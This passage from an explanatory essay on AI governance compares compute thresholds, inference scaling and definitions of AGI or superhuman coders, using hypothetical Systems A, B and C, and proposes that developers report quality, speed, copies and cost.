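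The law could count inference compute too, but Ord objects that the current approach is meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". The amount of inference compute depends on what each user does with the model, so the same file could be below the threshold at one time and above it at another.

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a later report for the research center GovAI, is less pessimistic. It concludes that governments don't necessarily have to abandon training-compute thresholds, because extra inference also helps heavily trained models, and the most capable models will probably still use a lot of both. It gives a wider range for the trade-off, estimating that ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then need 10 to 100 times the usual inference compute to match one at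 the EU threshold.

Ord considers two ways to improve the rules. A law could keep the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference. That would cover more of the right models but make the rule less clear. Alternatively, regulators could test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could do this under Article 51 of the AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office classify models by capability, but that California would have to change its law. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

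A further gap affects models that companies use only internally. According to Ord, the EU threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. A company could therefore use a million copies of a model for its own research before its obligations began.

### The three systems under each definition

To compare the definitions, suppose that Systems A, B and C all match top human experts in quality. The company that uses them has 500,000 H100s and 1,000 engineers and researchers, who each cost $150 an hour. For TED-AI, suppose the US has 50 million remote jobs and 10 million H100s.

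| Definition | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*-AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (*t*, 1,000)-AGI, with the same time limit for the AI | No | Only on work that divides | Only on work that doesn't divide |
| Superhuman coder | No | No, too slow | No, too few copies |
| Automated coder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| TED-AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| $25 per human-equivalent hour | No | Yes | Yes |
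| Anthropic: replaces all researchers at up to five times the cost | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: doubles the rate of progress | No | Probably | Unclear |
| EU: 10²⁵ operations in training | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |

The answers for the milestones, the $25 limit and Anthropic's replacement test assume that the company can make more copies at the same speed and price. The answers for Anthropic's test of progress assume the current numbers of copies, which are one of A, a million of B and one of C.

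A qualifies as *t*-AGI, but any limit on price or compute would rule it out. A claim that "AGI has arrived" under Ngo's definition could therefore refer to a machine that no employer would use.

B and C are harder to tell apart because they cost the same per hour of work. On 5% of its chips, the company can run 50,000 copies of B, more than the 30,000 agents that the definition of a superhuman coder requires, but each works only at human speed. It can run only 500 copies of C, though each is more than fast enough. With nine million chips, the company could meet the definition by running 30,000 copies of C, each slowed to 30 times human speed. It could not meet the definition with B, however many chips it had, because each copy would still work at human speed.

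The test of progress is the only one where C's size as built makes the answer uncertain. One copy of C does the work of about 440 employees, which would add 44% to the company's research labor. But with a λ of 0.5, a thousand researchers make only about 32 times as much progress as one, while C does its work in sequence and could make about 440 times as much. That would be almost 14 times the whole department's contribution. Neither calculation includes experiments, which would limit both C and B.

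### When the measuring stick moves

Sellers can cut prices at short notice without changing the model. At recent rates of decline, even System A would cost less than $25 an hour within about seven years. Each verdict would therefore need rechecking as prices fall.

The level of capability that a training-compute threshold corresponds to also changes over time, even though the number of operations stays the same. In Forethought, Ord notes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about 4-fold a year, partly because better algorithms needed less computation. New models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations can therefore do more each year.

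The cost of human labor varies by place. An AI that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than a person where wages are $50 an hour and more expensive where they are $4. Competition from AI may also lower wages, so a system that met the threshold could later fall below it because human labor had become cheaper. A fixed price such as $25 avoids both problems, though any particular figure is arbitrary. Wages help predict when companies will replace workers, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether an AI is dangerous.

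When a threshold is set as a share of a company's compute, the same AI can qualify at one company but not at another. Suppose one company has 500,000 H100s and a rival with the same number of engineers has 5 million. If the threshold is 5% of compute, an AI that needs 100,000 chips to do the work of a superhuman coder would qualify at the rival, where 5% is 250,000 chips, but not at the first company, where it is 25,000. If the first company laid off nine-tenths of its engineers, the AI would need only 10,000 chips and would qualify there too.

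The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by imagining that an automated coder or TED-AI is "dropped into" the present day, which fixes the hardware at the level of December 2025. Its definition of a superhuman coder sets no such date. The simplest remedy is to give the number of chips needed for each human-equivalent hour of work, which readers can then compare with any hardware they choose.

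Limits on inference compute are harder to enforce than limits on training compute. As Ord points out in his GovAI report, users can spread inference over many smaller data centers instead of one huge one, which makes export controls, data center inspections and checks on who is renting chips less effective. A criminal who has a copy of the model can also use enormous amounts of inference compute on one or two important tasks, such as planning a biological attack, without needing many chips at once.

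This is much less of a problem for models that run only on the developer's own service. The company already counts every token to charge for it, so it could report or limit heavy use. It can also use software to look for dangerous activity. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. On Systems B and C, a similar overhead would cost 20 cents per hour of work, compared with about $13 for human review, though the two would probably catch different problems. Customers could still split a large job between several accounts.

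If anyone can download a model, a government could limit its use only by supervising a large share of the world's chips. A more sensible rule would require testing the model before release with the largest budget a plausible attacker could afford. Like a training-compute threshold, this rule would apply to the model itself, but the test would also take its use into account.

### Four numbers instead of one threshold

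Developers could also report quality, speed, number of copies and cost separately. For the Bun translation, the report would list about 64 copies, 0.36 times human speed, 18% of the estimated human cost and 19 known faults. A manager can tell from these figures, but not from the label "human-level at programming", that the project was cheap and that using fewer copies would have made it slower.

The four numbers also let readers apply whichever definition they prefer. Someone who disagrees with the $25 limit can use $10, and someone who cares about the superhuman coder's speed can look at speed alone. The numbers must all come from the same work, because a developer could otherwise report the quality of a slow, expensive setting next to the price of a fast, cheap one. The best protection is to publish score curves with the speed and price at which the AI reached each score.

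Even then, the numbers will differ between tasks. Reporting four numbers for each of several kinds of work would be less misleading than reporting four averages, but more expensive, because people would have to do the same tasks for comparison. Anthropic has already found this kind of judgment difficult. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

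A law also needs a point at which obligations begin. Four numbers don't set one, so regulators would have to choose a threshold for each risk. For a single catastrophic attack, it could be the chance of success at a stated budget and number of attempts. For the replacement of workers, it could be the price of an hour's work, including the cost of checking it. For AI research, it could combine the rate of progress with the human-equivalent hours of research that a company's AI does each day.

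That last number is the hardest for outsiders to estimate. Prices are public, and researchers can test the quality and speed of a released model. But only the company knows how many copies it has assigned to its own research, or how capable its unreleased models are. Ord recommends that governments require companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them. If companies also had to disclose how much work those systems do internally, regulators could tell whether an unreleased model was running as a few copies or as a million.
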